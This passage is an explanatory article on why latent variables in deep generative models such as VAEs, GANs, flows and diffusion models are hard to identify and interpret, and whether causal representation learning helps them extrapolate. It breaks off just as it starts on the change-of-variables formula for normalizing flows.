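# Latent variables in deep generative models: why they resist interpretation, and whether causal structure helps models extrapolate

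## Latent variables, interpretation and the kinds of extrapolation

A deep generative model is a neural network that produces new data resembling the examples in its training set, such as images, sounds or measurements of gene activity. Most such models work from a list of hidden numbers. Each number is a latent variable, the whole list is the latent code z, and a network g, the decoder, turns the code into an observation x:

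x = g(z)

To make a new image, one draws z at random from a simple distribution, called the prior, and runs the decoder on it. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, meaning that each coordinate of z independently follows a bell curve centred on zero. The decoder g must supply all the structure in the images, and nothing in this procedure ties a coordinate of z to anything a person could name. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2023) observe in *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* that the latent variable "often lacks clear or tangible interpretation", and connect this to the models' difficulty in extrapolating.

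Many uses of deep generative models don't require the latent variables to have a clear meaning. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) distinguishes generation from understanding. Generation succeeds when the model's outputs have the same distribution as the data, whatever the code looks like, while understanding requires the right code and the right decoder. For instance, a biologist who models gene activity may want each latent variable to represent a biological process, and generating realistic artificial cells doesn't meet that need. Generation has advanced considerably without understanding, partly because models with very different codes can produce exactly the same distribution of outputs.

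### Four families of generative model

A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains the decoder together with an encoder, a network that maps each observation to a distribution over codes. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises distributions that differ from the Gaussian prior.

A standard generative adversarial network (GAN) has a decoder, called the generator, but no encoder. It trains the generator against a discriminator, a second network that classifies images as real or artificial. The generator learns to raise the discriminator's error rate.

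A normalizing flow's decoder is a chain of invertible steps, so running the chain backwards gives an exact encoder. Each step has a form that makes it efficient to compute how much the step stretches or squeezes volume, which allows the exact probability density of any observation to be calculated.

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove random noise that was added to the training data in many small steps. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, so in the basic version the natural candidate for a latent code is the starting noise, which is as large as the image.

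### What an interpretable latent variable has to do

Moran and Aragam describe an ideal case in which one part of the code stands for the style of an image and another for its content. Changing the style part then gives new images with the same content in a different style. The picture is appealing, and it bundles together three demands that can come apart:

- Repeatability: training the model again from a different random start finds the same variable.
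- Nameability: the variable tracks one generative factor, that is, one real property that varies across the data, such as an object's position or colour.
- Isolated control: changing the variable, with the rest of the code fixed, changes that factor in the output and nothing else.

Naming a latent variable is of little use unless the same variable appears when the model is retrained. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) imagine a model with one latent variable labelled "speech" and another labelled "music". If an equally good model spreads speech and music across several variables, the labels describe only how one training run happened to turn out.

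Identifiability is the theoretical counterpart of repeatability. Latent variables are identifiable when any two models that fit the data perfectly must agree on them, up to a stated set of allowed changes. The strength of this guarantee depends on which changes are allowed. In the lecture *Causal Representation Learning* (2026), Magliacane allows reordering of the variables and a separate transformation of each one, such as converting metres to feet or stretching one end of a scale. *DSReg* (2026) allows only relabelling and a change of sign. A guarantee that holds only up to rotation is much weaker, because a rotation can mix every variable with every other, so no single coordinate has a settled meaning.

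Identifiability is also an idealisation. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) notes that the guarantees assume infinite data and hold only for the training distribution. Two real training runs can learn different versions of a variable that they should share in theory.

A repeatable variable may still not match any concept people can name. Joshi and colleagues give an example from language models. If every change in the training texts shifts sentiment and topic together, even a method with an identifiability guarantee will not recover them separately, because the data never show one changing without the other. Being able to name a variable also doesn't guarantee that adjusting it changes only the named property. A variable can track an object's size across a whole dataset and still change the object's brightness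 when someone adjusts it by hand.

Researchers call a latent code disentangled when each variable tracks one generative factor, and entangled otherwise. This definition covers nameability fairly well but the other two demands less well. A high disentanglement score on one trained model is not evidence for either of those two.

### How a test case can be new

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, used dSprites, a set of small black-and-white images that each show one simple shape, varying in type, size, rotation and position. In one experiment, they removed all images with a square in the right half from the training data, but kept images with other shapes there and with squares on the left.

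A simpler version with two generative factors is enough to separate the cases that matter. The shape is a square or an ellipse, and its horizontal position runs from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. Ellipses occur in training at every position, but squares occur only up to 0.5. The support of a distribution is the set of values, or combinations of values, that occur in it. Here the support has a hole because it lacks pairs such as "square, 0.8", even though squares and the position 0.8 each occur in training.

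Producing or recognising a square at 0.8 is a test of recombination, and its difficulty depends on how many combinations are missing from the training data. Montero and colleagues divided each of their five factors into three bins, giving 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and removed only one for their mildest test. A model can handle that one by copying from similar combinations. Removing squares from the whole right half, at every size and rotation, leaves far fewer similar combinations to copy from.

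In interpolation, the test value is missing from the training data but lies within its range. Suppose no training image of either shape has a position between 0.2 and 0.3, and a test image has position 0.25. Schott and colleagues built such tests by leaving out values at regular intervals along each factor.

In extrapolation beyond the range, the missing value lies past every value in the training data. If neither shape ever appears to the right of 0.5, a request for either shape at 0.8 is an example. Montero and colleagues point out that composing familiar parts cannot help here, since one of the parts is unfamiliar. Both this kind of extrapolation and interpolation need a factor whose values have an order. Shapes have no order, so Schott and colleagues did not split their data by shape.

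All these test cases are out-of-distribution, which means only that they come from a different distribution than the training data. In each case, the distribution of the factors shifts but the rule that turns factors into images stays the same, so the test has a correct answer. Blurred or noisy test images, another common kind of shift, add a factor that the training data lacked.

The literature uses "extrapolation" loosely enough to cause confusion. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) train a model on images of two balls that are never both in the upper half, and then generate images in which both are. This is recombination as defined above, because each ball does appear in the upper half during training. Success on this task is therefore not evidence that the model can handle positions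 outside the training range.

The remaining kind of extrapolation is prediction under a new intervention, where someone changes the process that produces the data. Predicting the resulting data requires a model of that process.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and some independent noise by its own mechanism. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write each mechanism as an assignment,

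Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes ("parents") of Xᵢ and Uᵢ for its noise. The sign := marks a direction: the right side determines the left.

Suppose the squares and ellipses come from a machine that picks a shape S and then a position X:

S := square with probability 1/3, otherwise ellipse

X := U/2 if S is a square, and U if S is an ellipse

Here U is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Squares appear only in the left half, so the machine reproduces the gap in the training data.

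An intervention is an outside change to one mechanism that leaves the others unchanged. A hard intervention replaces the mechanism with a constant. For example, do(X := 0.8) sets X to 0.8 for every shape, whatever its type. A soft intervention alters the mechanism without fixing the value, for example by placing squares with the same rule as ellipses.

Intervening on the position gives a different result from observing it. Among images observed with a shape at 0.3, half contain a square, because squares make up a third of the images but occupy only half the width, which doubles their density there and makes it equal to that of the ellipses. If the position is instead set to 0.3, only a third of the images contain a square, because the rule for choosing shapes has not changed. At 0.8, none of the observed images contain a square, but under do(X := 0.8) a third still do. Intervening on the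 cause, S, gives the same result as observing it. Forcing S to be a square spreads the positions evenly over the left half, just as they are spread among images observed to contain squares.

Zhou and colleagues describe the same contrast in CausalGAN, an image generator with a causal model of facial attributes. Selecting faces with a moustache returned only men, while intervening to add a moustache also returned women.

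The images are not enough to tell which machine made them. Another machine could produce the same images in the same proportions by choosing the position first, with two thirds of the shapes on the left, and then picking a square half the time on the left and never on the right. Under this machine, do(X := 0.8) yields no squares. A third possibility, the closest to what happened to dSprites, is that shape and position do not influence each other and a researcher deleted the squares on the right afterwards. Schott and colleagues draw their causal diagram this way, with the correlation arising from selection. If the position is then set to 0.8 and nothing is deleted, half the shapes are squares. So the predicted share of squares is one third, zero or one half, and however many training images there are, deciding between these predictions requires a further assumption or an actual intervention.

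### Two claims about causal latent variables

Causal representation learning is the attempt to learn latent variables, and the causal relations among them, from raw data such as pixels. In a generative model it means replacing the prior of unrelated Gaussian coordinates with a structural causal model over z. Moran and Aragam present a simple version:

x = f(z) + ε, with z = Az + ν

The function f is the decoder and ε is observation noise. An entry of the matrix A is nonzero when one latent variable directly influences another, and ν contains the independent noise of each latent variable. The model must therefore recover both the latent variables and the direct influences between them.

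Its advocates expect two benefits.

Interpretability claim: latent variables with a causal definition are easier to interpret.

Extrapolation claim: models with such variables cope better with out-of-distribution cases.

There is a plausible argument for each. A causal variable is by definition something one could change without altering the other mechanisms, which gives it a meaning that a direction in a Gaussian latent space lacks. Changing it also comes close to isolated control, though the change will normally carry through to its effects, so "nothing else changes" has to mean that no other mechanism changes.

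Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the extrapolation claim with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different numbers of stations at each altitude, but the physical process by which altitude lowers temperature is much the same in both. A model that stores this process separately can learn it in one country and apply it in the other. They assume more generally that mechanisms do not inform or influence one another, and on that basis they write of knowledge that "holds beyond the support of an observed data distribution".

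Moran and Aragam describe the advantages of causal models for interpretation and transfer as "widely believed", which is fair. Zhou and colleagues list both advantages among the reasons for building causality into generative models. Their example of better extrapolation, a woman with a moustache, is a recombination, because the data contain both women and moustaches.

The extrapolation claim does not follow from the interpretability claim, because a model that has found the real factors may still fail to combine them correctly in new ways. Suppose two models have both recovered shape and position from the square-and-ellipse images, and both satisfy all three demands on everything in the training data. Given the latent values for a square at 0.8, one decoder draws a square and the other draws an ellipse. Both fit the training data perfectly, because the training data contain no square at 0.8.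 Lachapelle and colleagues make the general point that a disentangled decoder can match the true one throughout the training support and differ from it outside, unless something further restricts the decoders under consideration.

Montero and colleagues observed this failure in practice. They gave a decoder the true factor values as its code, so it had no factors to discover, and it still failed to draw the missing squares on the right. The more disentangled of their other models tended to substitute the most similar shape that appeared at that position in the training data.

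Good latent variables can still be useful outside the training data. When Schott and colleagues gave a network codes that stayed disentangled on the test images as well, it predicted the factors almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.99 (1 is perfect). Disentanglement that persists outside the training distribution is therefore very valuable, but a guarantee about the training distribution does not ensure it.

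A model can also extrapolate without interpretable latent variables. If a model draws every unseen case correctly, we can scramble its code with any invertible transformation and build the reverse transformation into the decoder. The new model produces all the same images, including the unseen ones, from variables that nobody can interpret.

Knowing the right causal model does not solve this problem either. In the example with the machine that picks a shape and then a position, the causal model correctly predicts that a third of the shapes at 0.8 will be squares after the intervention. But the decoder has to draw those squares, and the causal model does not constrain the decoder's output for codes that did not occur in training.

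## Why data alone cannot fix what a latent variable means

The trouble with latent codes already appears in linear factor analysis, a much older method that explains many measured features with a few hidden factors:

x = Bz + ε

The matrix B holds the loadings, which measure how strongly each factor affects each feature, and ε is noise. The factors z usually have the same standard Gaussian prior as the code of a deep generative model.

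Suppose students take a reading test and an arithmetic test. Ignoring noise, let the reading score equal z₁ and the arithmetic score equal z₂. Now define two other factors:

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

A psychologist might interpret a as general ability and b as a leaning towards arithmetic. The reading score is then (a − b)/√2 and the arithmetic score is (a + b)/√2. If z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians, so are a and b, and the two models predict the same distribution of scores. Testing more students therefore cannot settle whether there are two separate abilities or one general ability and a leaning towards arithmetic.

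Going from z to (a, b) is a rotation by 45 degrees, and any other angle works too. For every rotation matrix P,

Bz = (BP)(Pᵀz)

Rotating the loadings and applying the opposite rotation to the factors leaves x unchanged. Rotation doesn't change a standard Gaussian, so the rotated factors Pᵀz have the same prior as before. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) add a counting argument in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its means and covariances. With ten features and ten factors, the data supply 55 distinct variances and covariances, while B has 100 unknown entries.

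### Why non-Gaussian factors help a linear model

If z₁ and z₂ are instead independent and uniform over the same interval, a student with the highest possible a must have the highest z₁ and the highest z₂, so b must be zero. So a and b are no longer independent, and a model that requires independent factors can rule them out. Only the original factors are independent, up to their order, sign and scale. Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on this, and can separate the voices in a room using recordings from several microphones. Mixing independent variables generally brings the result closer to a Gaussian, so an ICA algorithm can search for the least Gaussian combinations of the recordings.

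Hyvärinen and colleagues prove the result for factors with smooth densities. Suppose two sets of independent factors, s and t, explain the same data. After rescaling every factor to variance 1, t = Rs for some matrix R that rotates or reflects. Because the entries of t are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of one-variable terms, so its mixed second derivatives are all zero. In terms of s, this means RDRᵀ is diagonal at every point, where D is the diagonal matrix of second derivatives of the log densities of s. For Gaussian factors, D is the same multiple of the identity everywhere, so every R satisfies this condition. For other densities, the second derivatives vary, so at some point the entries of D all differ. At that point, RDRᵀ is diagonal only if R does no more than reorder the factors and flip their signs. The argument allows at most one Gaussian factor.

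### A flexible decoder brings the ambiguity back

Assuming that the latent variables are independent is not enough to identify them when the decoder can be any smooth invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are then always infinitely many solutions with independent latent variables, and that these solutions differ in non-trivial ways.

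Darmois gave one way to build such a solution in 1952. For each student, let y₁ be the percentile of the reading score among all students. Let y₂ be the percentile of the arithmetic score among students with the same reading score. Within each such group, y₂ spreads evenly from 0 to 1, so y₁ and y₂ are independent. Together they determine both scores exactly. Starting with arithmetic gives a different independent pair, and so does starting with almost any smooth combination of the two scores. If independence is the only requirement, any observed variable could therefore count as one of the hidden factors, a result that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes as absurd.

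Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that the construction works even when the true factors depend on each other. So a perfect fit by a model with independent latent variables is not evidence that the true factors are independent, or that the model has found them.

Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, credit the 1999 paper with a second construction. It rearranges the codes among themselves without changing their overall distribution. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, used a version of it to prove the best-known negative result about disentanglement. Their Theorem 1 takes any prior over two or more independent latent variables, p(z) =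 ∏ᵢ p(zᵢ). It states that infinitely many invertible functions f, from the set of possible codes to itself, satisfy both of these conditions:

∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every u

P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for all u

Under the first condition, a small change to any one old variable changes every new variable, so the two codes are completely entangled. Under the second, the new code f(z) has the same distribution as the old one.

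The proof gives a recipe for f. If each variable is uniform between 0 and 1, the recipe is

f(u) = Φ(AΦ⁻¹(u))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts each variable from a percentile to the Gaussian value at that percentile, A is a rotation matrix with no zero entries, and Φ converts the results back to percentiles. Other priors need one more conversion at the start and another at the end.

Take images of a shape whose horizontal position and brightness vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and let A rotate by 45 degrees:

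| Position, brightness | As Gaussian values | After rotation | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.84, 0.50) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.76, 0.76) |
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.84, 0.84) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0.50, 0.92) |

Moving the shape from 0.84 to 0.50 at constant brightness changes both new variables from 0.76 to 0.50. Brightening the shape from 0.50 to 0.84 without moving it lowers the first new variable and raises the second. Each new variable therefore mixes position and brightness, yet the two are uniform and independent, just like the originals. A linear model with uniform factors would rule out this mixing. A nonlinear decoder allows it because the decoder can include the conversion to Gaussian values, and independent Gaussian factors stay independent under any rotation.

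Let g be a decoder that draws every image correctly from position and brightness. The decoder g(f⁻¹(v)) draws the same image from v = (0.76, 0.76) that g draws from (0.84, 0.50). If both decoders receive uniform random codes, they produce the same images in the same proportions, so any measure of fit that depends only on the distribution of images gives them the same score. More data would help estimate that distribution more precisely, and a larger network might fit it better, but neither would give us a reason to choose one code over the other.

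Locatello and colleagues show what this means for learning methods. A method trained only on images cannot distinguish a world where position and brightness produced the images from one where the twisted pair did, so whatever code it returns is entangled with the true factors in at least one of them. When they call unsupervised disentanglement "fundamentally impossible" without inductive biases, they mean that nothing guarantees a method will find the right code, though it may still do so through luck or a bias that happens to suit the data.

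### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, but as Locatello and colleagues point out, real images come from a physical world with a great deal of structure. They argue that a method needs inductive biases both in the model, to favour a particular set of solutions, and in the data, so that those solutions match the real process. They trained more than 12,000 models to investigate whether existing methods have suitable biases.

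The reply is right that the two decoders in the example are different functions, even though they produce the same images, and that a rule about which decoders are allowed can select one of them. But the rule must be true of the process that produced the data. A good fit can't establish that, because a decoder paired with the wrong code may fit equally well. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) restates the position that independent variables and a deterministic decoder give no meaningful guarantee without further assumptions.

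### Restricting how factors change the output

A milder restriction than linearity is to require the decoder to be a conformal map, which preserves angles. At any given code, equal small steps in different latent variables must then change the output by equal amounts and in perpendicular directions. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that for two latent variables, this restriction and some further assumptions leave only a rotation undetermined. For three or more, Buchholz and colleagues proved identifiability up to order, sign, a shift and a common scale, provided that at most one latent variable is Gaussian. They also showed that some natural-looking restrictions, such as requiring the decoder to preserve volume, still allow false solutions.

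Independent mechanism analysis, which Gresele and colleagues introduced, keeps the perpendicular directions and drops the equal amounts. Its motivation is causal. In a room full of conversations, nobody has tuned the position of one speaker to the position of another, so each voice should affect the recordings in its own way. To express this mathematically, they use the Jacobian, the matrix whose i-th column lists how every part of the output responds to a small change in zᵢ. The columns must be orthogonal to each other:

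(∂g/∂zᵢ)ᵀ(∂g/∂zⱼ) = 0 for i ≠ j

Gresele and colleagues proved that this condition excludes Darmois's solutions whenever the observed variables depend on each other. If the true decoder is also conformal, the condition excludes most solutions of the rotated-Gaussian kind in the table.

Even together, orthogonality and independence do not always identify the latent variables. Suppose a camera records the position of a ball on a field, and the positions follow a round Gaussian distribution. The x and y coordinates are independent and act in perpendicular directions, and the same is true of the distance and angle from the centre. Gresele and colleagues acknowledge this exception. For orthogonal decoders in general, Buchholz and colleagues proved only a local guarantee, which rules out false solutions reachable by gradually distorting the true one. They left open whether the guarantee holds globally.

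*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) offers a global guarantee that doesn't require independent factors. It assumes instead that every combination of factor values can occur. Altitude and temperature meet this condition despite being correlated, since a heated room on a mountain is possible. The decoder must also be invertible and analytic, a strong form of smoothness. A more technical condition requires, roughly, that any difference in how the latent directions of any two allowed decoders turn already appears when the factors vary one at a time.

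To test the theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows on simulated data with three, six or nine factors. Half the flows had a penalty for non-orthogonal Jacobians. All of them fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often recovered them almost perfectly. This is strong evidence that a model can fit data well without recovering the factors behind it, but it is weaker evidence about real data, because the simulated decoders were orthogonal by design. Simon and colleagues also describe enforcing orthogonality efficiently in high dimensions as an open problem.

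Their theorem is compatible with Theorem 1, although they present it as a challenge to the accepted impossibility result. Theorem 1 allows any assumption strong enough to exclude the twisted codes. The dispute is over whether their assumptions describe the factors people care about, and there are reasons to doubt that they do.

One reason is that which code the theorem favours can depend on which combinations of values are possible. On a rectangular field, every pairing of x and y occurs, so the theorem favours those coordinates. On the bend of a running track, every pairing of distance and angle occurs but many pairings of x and y do not, so the theorem favours distance and angle. In the earlier example, squares never appear in the right half of the image, so some pairings of shape and position are missing and the theorem's assumption fails.

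Orthogonality can also conflict with ordinary concepts. In an image of a bright object on a black background, making the object brighter adds light to all its pixels, including those at its blurred edge. Making it larger also adds light at the edge, so the two changes overlap and are not orthogonal. An orthogonal decoder therefore cannot have brightness and size as separate latent variables. If one variable controls brightness alone, the other has to dim the object as it grows. Simon and colleagues treat orthogonal influence as a defining property, but by that definition brightness and size would not both count as meaningful concepts.

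### Sparse and piecewise decoders

Another approach restricts which features each factor can affect. In factor analysis, an anchor feature is one that depends on a single factor. If every factor has at least two anchors, rotating the factors would break the pattern of zeros in the loadings, which removes the rotational ambiguity. Moran and Aragam describe a nonlinear version in which a mask selects the factors that enter each feature. With anchors and further assumptions about the decoder and the covariance of the factors, the latent variables are identifiable up to their order and a separate transformation of each. This work also includes a weaker requirement, the subset condition, under which the features that one factor affects must not all be among those that another factor affects.

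These assumptions suit some data much better than others. A biologist can reasonably hope that a few genes respond to only one biological process, and nobody has to know in advance which genes they are. But in images of a single moving shape, a pixel that responds to the shape's position will usually also respond to its size and brightness, so there may be no anchors.

Another line of work relies on the fact that many neural networks are already piecewise affine. A decoder built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, divides the latent space into regions and applies a linear map plus a shift in each. Moran and Aragam report that such decoders are identifiable up to one overall affine map when the prior is a mixture of distinct Gaussian clusters and no two codes give the same observation. The clusters play the same role as non-Gaussian factors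 in linear ICA, because a lopsided arrangement of clusters looks different after a rotation.

Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, removes the requirement that different codes give different observations, and even allows the decoder to jump at the boundaries between regions. Three other assumptions take over:

- No affine change of coordinates maps the mixture of clusters onto itself. Two clusters of equal weight and identical shape already break this rule, because a reflection through the midpoint swaps them.
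- Each piece of the decoder has a boundary, visible in the data, where that piece alone switches on or off.
- No two pairings of a cluster with a piece produce the same Gaussian in the data.

The main guarantee again holds only up to an affine map, so the variables may still be mixed. To separate them, Wu needs more conditions, including independence between the variables within each cluster. The theory also assumes that the code has as many dimensions as the observation, whereas models usually use a short code for a large image. Earlier methods avoided some of these conditions by using an observed label, such as a time stamp, for each group of data. Wu doesn't use labels, but says that the approach replaces one set of assumptions with another.

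## Latent codes in variational autoencoders and normalizing flows

VAEs and normalizing flows usually use a standard Gaussian prior, so rotated versions of either model's latent code can fit the data equally well. The rotation a trained model learns depends on details that its designers mostly chose for other reasons, such as reducing computation. In a VAE, the most important of these is the random noise in the encoder.

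### How a VAE learns its code

For each training image x, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for every latent variable. Training then draws a code at random around the means:

zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ

Each εⱼ is fresh standard Gaussian noise. The decoder turns this code into a reconstruction, and training adjusts both networks to raise the objective

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

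Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for the image, and p(z) is the prior. The objective is usually called the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds log p(x), the log-density the whole model assigns to the image.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. A common type of decoder outputs an average image plus Gaussian pixel noise of variance v. The term is then, up to a constant, minus the squared pixel error divided by 2v. The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. For Gaussians it equals

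½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

This penalty is zero when every μⱼ is 0 and every σⱼ is 1. It pulls the codes of all images towards the centre and widens the noise until it is as broad as the prior. Accurate reconstruction instead needs codes that lie far apart and have little noise. A variable with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the penalty for that image, so using it improves the overall objective only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that. Generative factors do not appear in either term.

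### Variables that the decoder ignores

Training tends to sort the variables into active and passive groups. Active variables have little noise and carry information about the image. Passive variables have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1 for every image, and the decoder ignores them. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, tested a simplified penalty that assumes this split. On all five datasets, the simplified penalty stayed within 3% of the true penalty for more than 90% of training.

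Passive latent variables do no harm if the active ones are enough to represent the data. In *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) trained a VAE with ten latent variables on images of shapes that varied in position, size and rotation. Five variables encoded these factors, with two sharing rotation, and the other five stayed at the prior.

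Problems arise when a variable that should carry a factor becomes passive. In the extreme case, called posterior collapse, every variable becomes passive and the code contains no information about the image. Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, starts from an exact rule for linear decoders. Each latent variable corresponds to one main direction of variation in the data, and the squared strength of its effect equals the data's variance in that direction minus the decoder's noise variance v. Suppose the variances are 9, 4 and 0.5. If v is 1, the squared strengths are 8 and 3, and the third direction has no corresponding variable. If v is above 9, all three variables become passive.

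In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the threshold for complete collapse to nonlinear networks. They derive that a VAE with Gaussian noise collapses when v exceeds the data's largest variance in any direction. In a test on artificial data whose largest variance was 1, the KL penalty fell to zero once v reached 1, as predicted.

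The threshold below which a VAE treats a difference as noise depends on pixels, which matters for interpreting its latent codes. Whether a person's eyes are open changes very few pixels in a photograph, so a VAE may treat the difference as noise even though a viewer notices it at once.

A very flexible decoder can also make the code unnecessary. Li and colleagues show that if the decoder can represent any distribution, a model that ignores its code reaches the same best score as one that encodes the data perfectly. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes the split between active and passive variables as both a sign of collapse and a cause of further collapse. It lists remedies such as changing the weight of the penalty and allowing more flexible encoder distributions. These can keep more variables in use, but each variable may still mix several factors.

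### Codes that training never visited

The KL penalty compares the prior with the codes of one image at a time, and doesn't ensure that the codes of all images together match the prior. If a VAE with one latent variable is trained on two equally common images, the combined distribution of codes is the average of two Gaussians. This average is a standard Gaussian only if both Gaussians are, and then the codes contain no information about which image they came from. Li and colleagues note that the same can happen with other data, so that the codes match the prior exactly only if they collapse.

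If the encoder instead places the two images at −1 and 1 with standard deviations of 0.1, it leaves a gap between them. About 38% of random draws from the prior fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where the decoder has had almost no training, so its output there depends on how the network interpolates.

Researchers often interpret a latent variable by moving it through its range, holding the others fixed, and looking at how the image changes. If the path crosses a gap in the latent space, some of the changes they see have no basis in the data. Larger datasets can leave smaller gaps.

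### Codes that follow pixel differences

The encoder's noise sometimes moves a code into an area that belongs to a different image, and the decoder reconstructs the wrong one. Training can reduce the resulting reconstruction error by placing the codes of images with similar pixels close together. Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, found that distances between codes in a trained VAE followed the pixel differences between images. They argue that VAEs look disentangled on standard benchmarks because pixel differences there happen to match differences in the factors. For instance, shapes that differ more in size overlap less, so their pixels differ more.

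This can fail, for example, with images of a chess piece on a plain board. Moving the piece by one square empties one square and fills another, and so does moving it across the board. All positions are therefore equally far apart in pixels, and the reconstruction error does not reflect their order. Michlo and colleagues built a dataset with this property. People could still easily name its factors, but the leading VAE methods failed to disentangle them. Changing the reconstruction error to reflect the factors made disentanglement possible again.

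Higgins and colleagues had found a related effect when they removed intermediate positions, sizes and rotations from their data. Neighbouring images then overlapped less, and disentanglement got worse. They also found that reconstruction quality was a poor guide to disentanglement, because the sharpest reconstructions often came from entangled codes.

### Why VAE variables sometimes line up with factors

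Pixel distances alone cannot explain why a factor would line up with a single variable, because rotating the code leaves the distances between codes unchanged. Rolínek and colleagues prove that the VAE objective also has no preferred rotation if the encoder's noise can stretch in any direction. But standard encoders use a diagonal posterior, which means that each variable has its own independent noise and the cloud of possible codes around each image can stretch only along the axes.

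Suppose a small step in position changes an image three times as much as an equal step in brightness, and the two changes are perpendicular, in the sense that their pixel changes are orthogonal vectors. If one variable tracks each factor, the encoder's noise causes an average squared error of

9σ₁² + σ₂²

For active variables, the penalty on noise depends almost entirely on log σ₁ + log σ₂, so fixing the penalty fixes the product σ₁σ₂ at some value c. The smallest possible error is then 6c, which the encoder reaches by adding three times as much noise to brightness as to position.

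Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes each variable an equal mix of position and brightness. The error becomes 5σ₁² + 5σ₂², and its minimum rises to 10c. The encoder can no longer put most of its noise in the direction that adds the least error, because that direction no longer lines up with either variable. The objective therefore favours the unrotated code.

Rolínek and colleagues generalise this to nonlinear decoders. With a slightly modified error term, and with the average codes fixed except for their local orientation, they prove that the best decoder has a Jacobian with orthogonal columns at every training image. This is the same condition that independent mechanism analysis imposes deliberately. They tested the explanation on dSprites, including a version of the model whose noise could stretch in any direction:

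| Model | Disentanglement (1 is best) | Distance from orthogonality (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, which gives the KL penalty extra weight | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Standard VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE with noise in any direction | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 | 1.62 |

Allowing noise in any direction removed most of the benefit, which is good evidence that the benefit comes from restricting the noise's direction. But a score of 0.33 is still low, so a tendency towards orthogonality is far from guaranteeing disentanglement.

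Allen gives a more exact account, starting from the distribution of outputs that results from feeding random codes to the decoder. The mathematical name for this distribution is the pushforward of the prior. Allen defines a code as disentangled when the pushforward splits into independent one-dimensional parts, one for each latent variable. For a smooth decoder that never gives two codes the same output, Allen proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

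- Each latent variable moves the output in a direction perpendicular to the others.
- The strength of each variable's effect doesn't depend on the values of the others.

The second condition rules out distance and angle as variables for the ball's position on a field, because changing the angle by one degree moves a distant ball farther than a near one.

A VAE encourages these conditions through its noise. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the encoder's noise for an image x, the best Gaussian encoder satisfies

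Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βv) E[JᵀJ − (x − g(z))ᵀH]

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty (1 in a standard VAE), J is the decoder's Jacobian, and H contains the decoder's second derivatives. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ measure how much the effects of different latent variables overlap. A diagonal Σ can satisfy the equation only if the off-diagonal entries on the right-hand side average to zero.

### When the alignment breaks down

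The equation constrains only the average of a sum of two terms, so the second derivatives can cancel overlaps between the variables' effects, as can overlaps of the opposite sign at other codes. It also applies only where the encoder places its noise. Allen points out that a low β makes the noise narrow, which limits disentanglement to small and possibly disconnected regions of the latent space. A variable could then represent one factor in one region and a mixture of factors in another.

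Alignment also fails when two factors have equally strong effects. If position and brightness in the earlier example both had strength 3, the smallest error would be 18c at every rotation. Moving a round spot sideways changes the image as much as moving it up or down, so the noise argument gives no reason to prefer these directions to the diagonals. Higgins and colleagues still found that position usually lined up with the horizontal and vertical axes, though they say that nothing guarantees it.

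Finally, the preference for perpendicular effects can be a disadvantage, because an orthogonal decoder cannot separate some factors people care about, such as brightness and size. Allen's identifiability theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the true decoder also satisfies both conditions.

### How flows keep information without organising it

A normalizing flow has no noisy encoder and no unused variables. Its encoder f is an invertible function, so the code must have as many numbers as the image: 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Training raises the exact log-density of the data, given by the change-of-variables formula:

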